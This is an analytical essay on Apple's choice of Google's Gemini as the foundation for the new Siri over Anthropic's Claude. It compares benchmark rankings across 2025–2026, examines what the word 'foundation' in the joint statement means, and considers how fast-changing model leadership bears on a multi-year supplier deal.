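| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Model of May 22: 143 | o3-pro: 147 | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 145 |
| November 18, 2025 | Behind Google | GPT-5.1: three points behind Google | Gemini 3 Pro: first |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5: 49 | GPT-5.2: 50 | Gemini 3 Pro: 48 |
| Some weeks later | Claude Opus 4.6: 53 | GPT-5.2: 51 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 57 |
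| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2: first | GPT-6.2 Astra: second | Gemini 4 Neon: third |

Gemini 3 Pro put Google first in this index for the first time on November 18, 2025, eight weeks before Apple announced the deal. But Bloomberg had already reported on November 5 that the companies were finalizing their agreement, so the new model could have influenced the choice only if Apple saw it early. This is possible, since Google gave Artificial Analysis access before the release and could have done the same for a large customer.

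Gemini 3 Pro's results were also mixed on abilities that Siri needs. It came second on two tests of using software tools, which resemble the planner's job. On a test of factual knowledge, when it did not give a correct answer, it gave a wrong one 88 percent of the time instead of responding that it did not know. This matters for Siri because an assistant that cannot find a flight in the user's messages should tell the user so. Gemini 3.1 Pro reduced that rate by 38 percentage points, but Google released it after the announcement.

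By early 2026, around the time of Apple's statement, an independent ranking put Gemini 3 Pro two points behind the leader and one point behind Claude, which The Decoder called a three-way tie. The ranking therefore shows that Google's model was about as good as its competitors, but not that it was the best.

In June 2025, when Apple reportedly put Claude first, Anthropic was third in Epoch's index. Artificial Analysis (2025) had judged in May that Google was drawing level with OpenAI at the front, so Gemini was not a weak candidate. Apple's tests evidently rewarded something that Epoch's index did not. If so, Gemini's later rise in a general index does not show that it overtook Claude in Apple's tests.

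Which model ranks higher can depend on the task. In a test of understanding long stories, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92 percent and Anthropic's model 61 percent. In ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, Anthropic's model scored 9 percent and Gemini 5 percent. Apple would therefore not have contradicted itself if it had preferred Claude for planning and Gemini for summarizing long messages.

Another answer is that "foundation" refers to more than the quality of a model's responses. The statement's wording allows this, since the companies wrote that Apple's models would be based on Gemini and on Google's "cloud technology", and then described the most capable foundation as "Google's AI technology", not Gemini. A slightly weaker model that Apple could adapt, distill and run at scale might well be a better foundation than a slightly stronger one with fewer rights. This fits what Apple later built. But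 such a broad meaning would fit almost any choice, and many readers understood the phrase more narrowly. Kahn and Nolan described it as the "ultimate validation" of Gemini.

Apple may also have worded the statement to be polite to its new partner, but that would not explain why it chose Google. The statement appeared on Google's blog, and both companies had to accept it. Cook repeated the phrase almost word for word 17 days later, which suggests that Apple had prepared it.

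Reading "foundation" broadly, and allowing for some courtesy, resolves the conflict best because it doesn't assume an unreported test. Apple could sincerely have considered Google's whole offer the strongest while ranking Claude's answers higher. It is also possible that the test results changed late, especially if the custom version of Gemini did better at Siri's tasks than the public one.

### What changing rankings mean for a multi-year deal

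All three suppliers led the Artificial Analysis index at some point between November 2025 and November 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first as recently as October 28, 2026, and Anthropic took the lead less than two weeks later. Apple could not rebuild Siri every time the lead changed, since it took about eight months to get from the announcement with Google to a release.

Models also fall behind quickly. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked second of the 120 models in Epoch's index when Google released it in June 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Pro (Jun 2025)*. It is now tied for 101st of 248. The index's top score has risen 26 points since then, or about one and a half points a month. At that rate, the four-point gap between OpenAI and Anthropic in June 2025 amounted to less than three months of progress.

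A small lead on the day of the decision matters little in a contract that lasts several years. Apple had more reason to ask which supplier's models would stay among the best, and whether Apple would get each new version at a predictable price. Google's models have been at or near the top since the announcement, which supports the choice on the first question.

The second point is uncertain. The joint statement covers "the next generation" of Apple's models, and neither company has promised that later generations will use newer versions of Gemini. According to *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, Apple plans to let other companies' models work with its Foundation Models Framework, the software through which apps use Apple's AI. App developers could then switch to whichever model is best at the time, while Siri would still depend on what Apple and Google had agreed.
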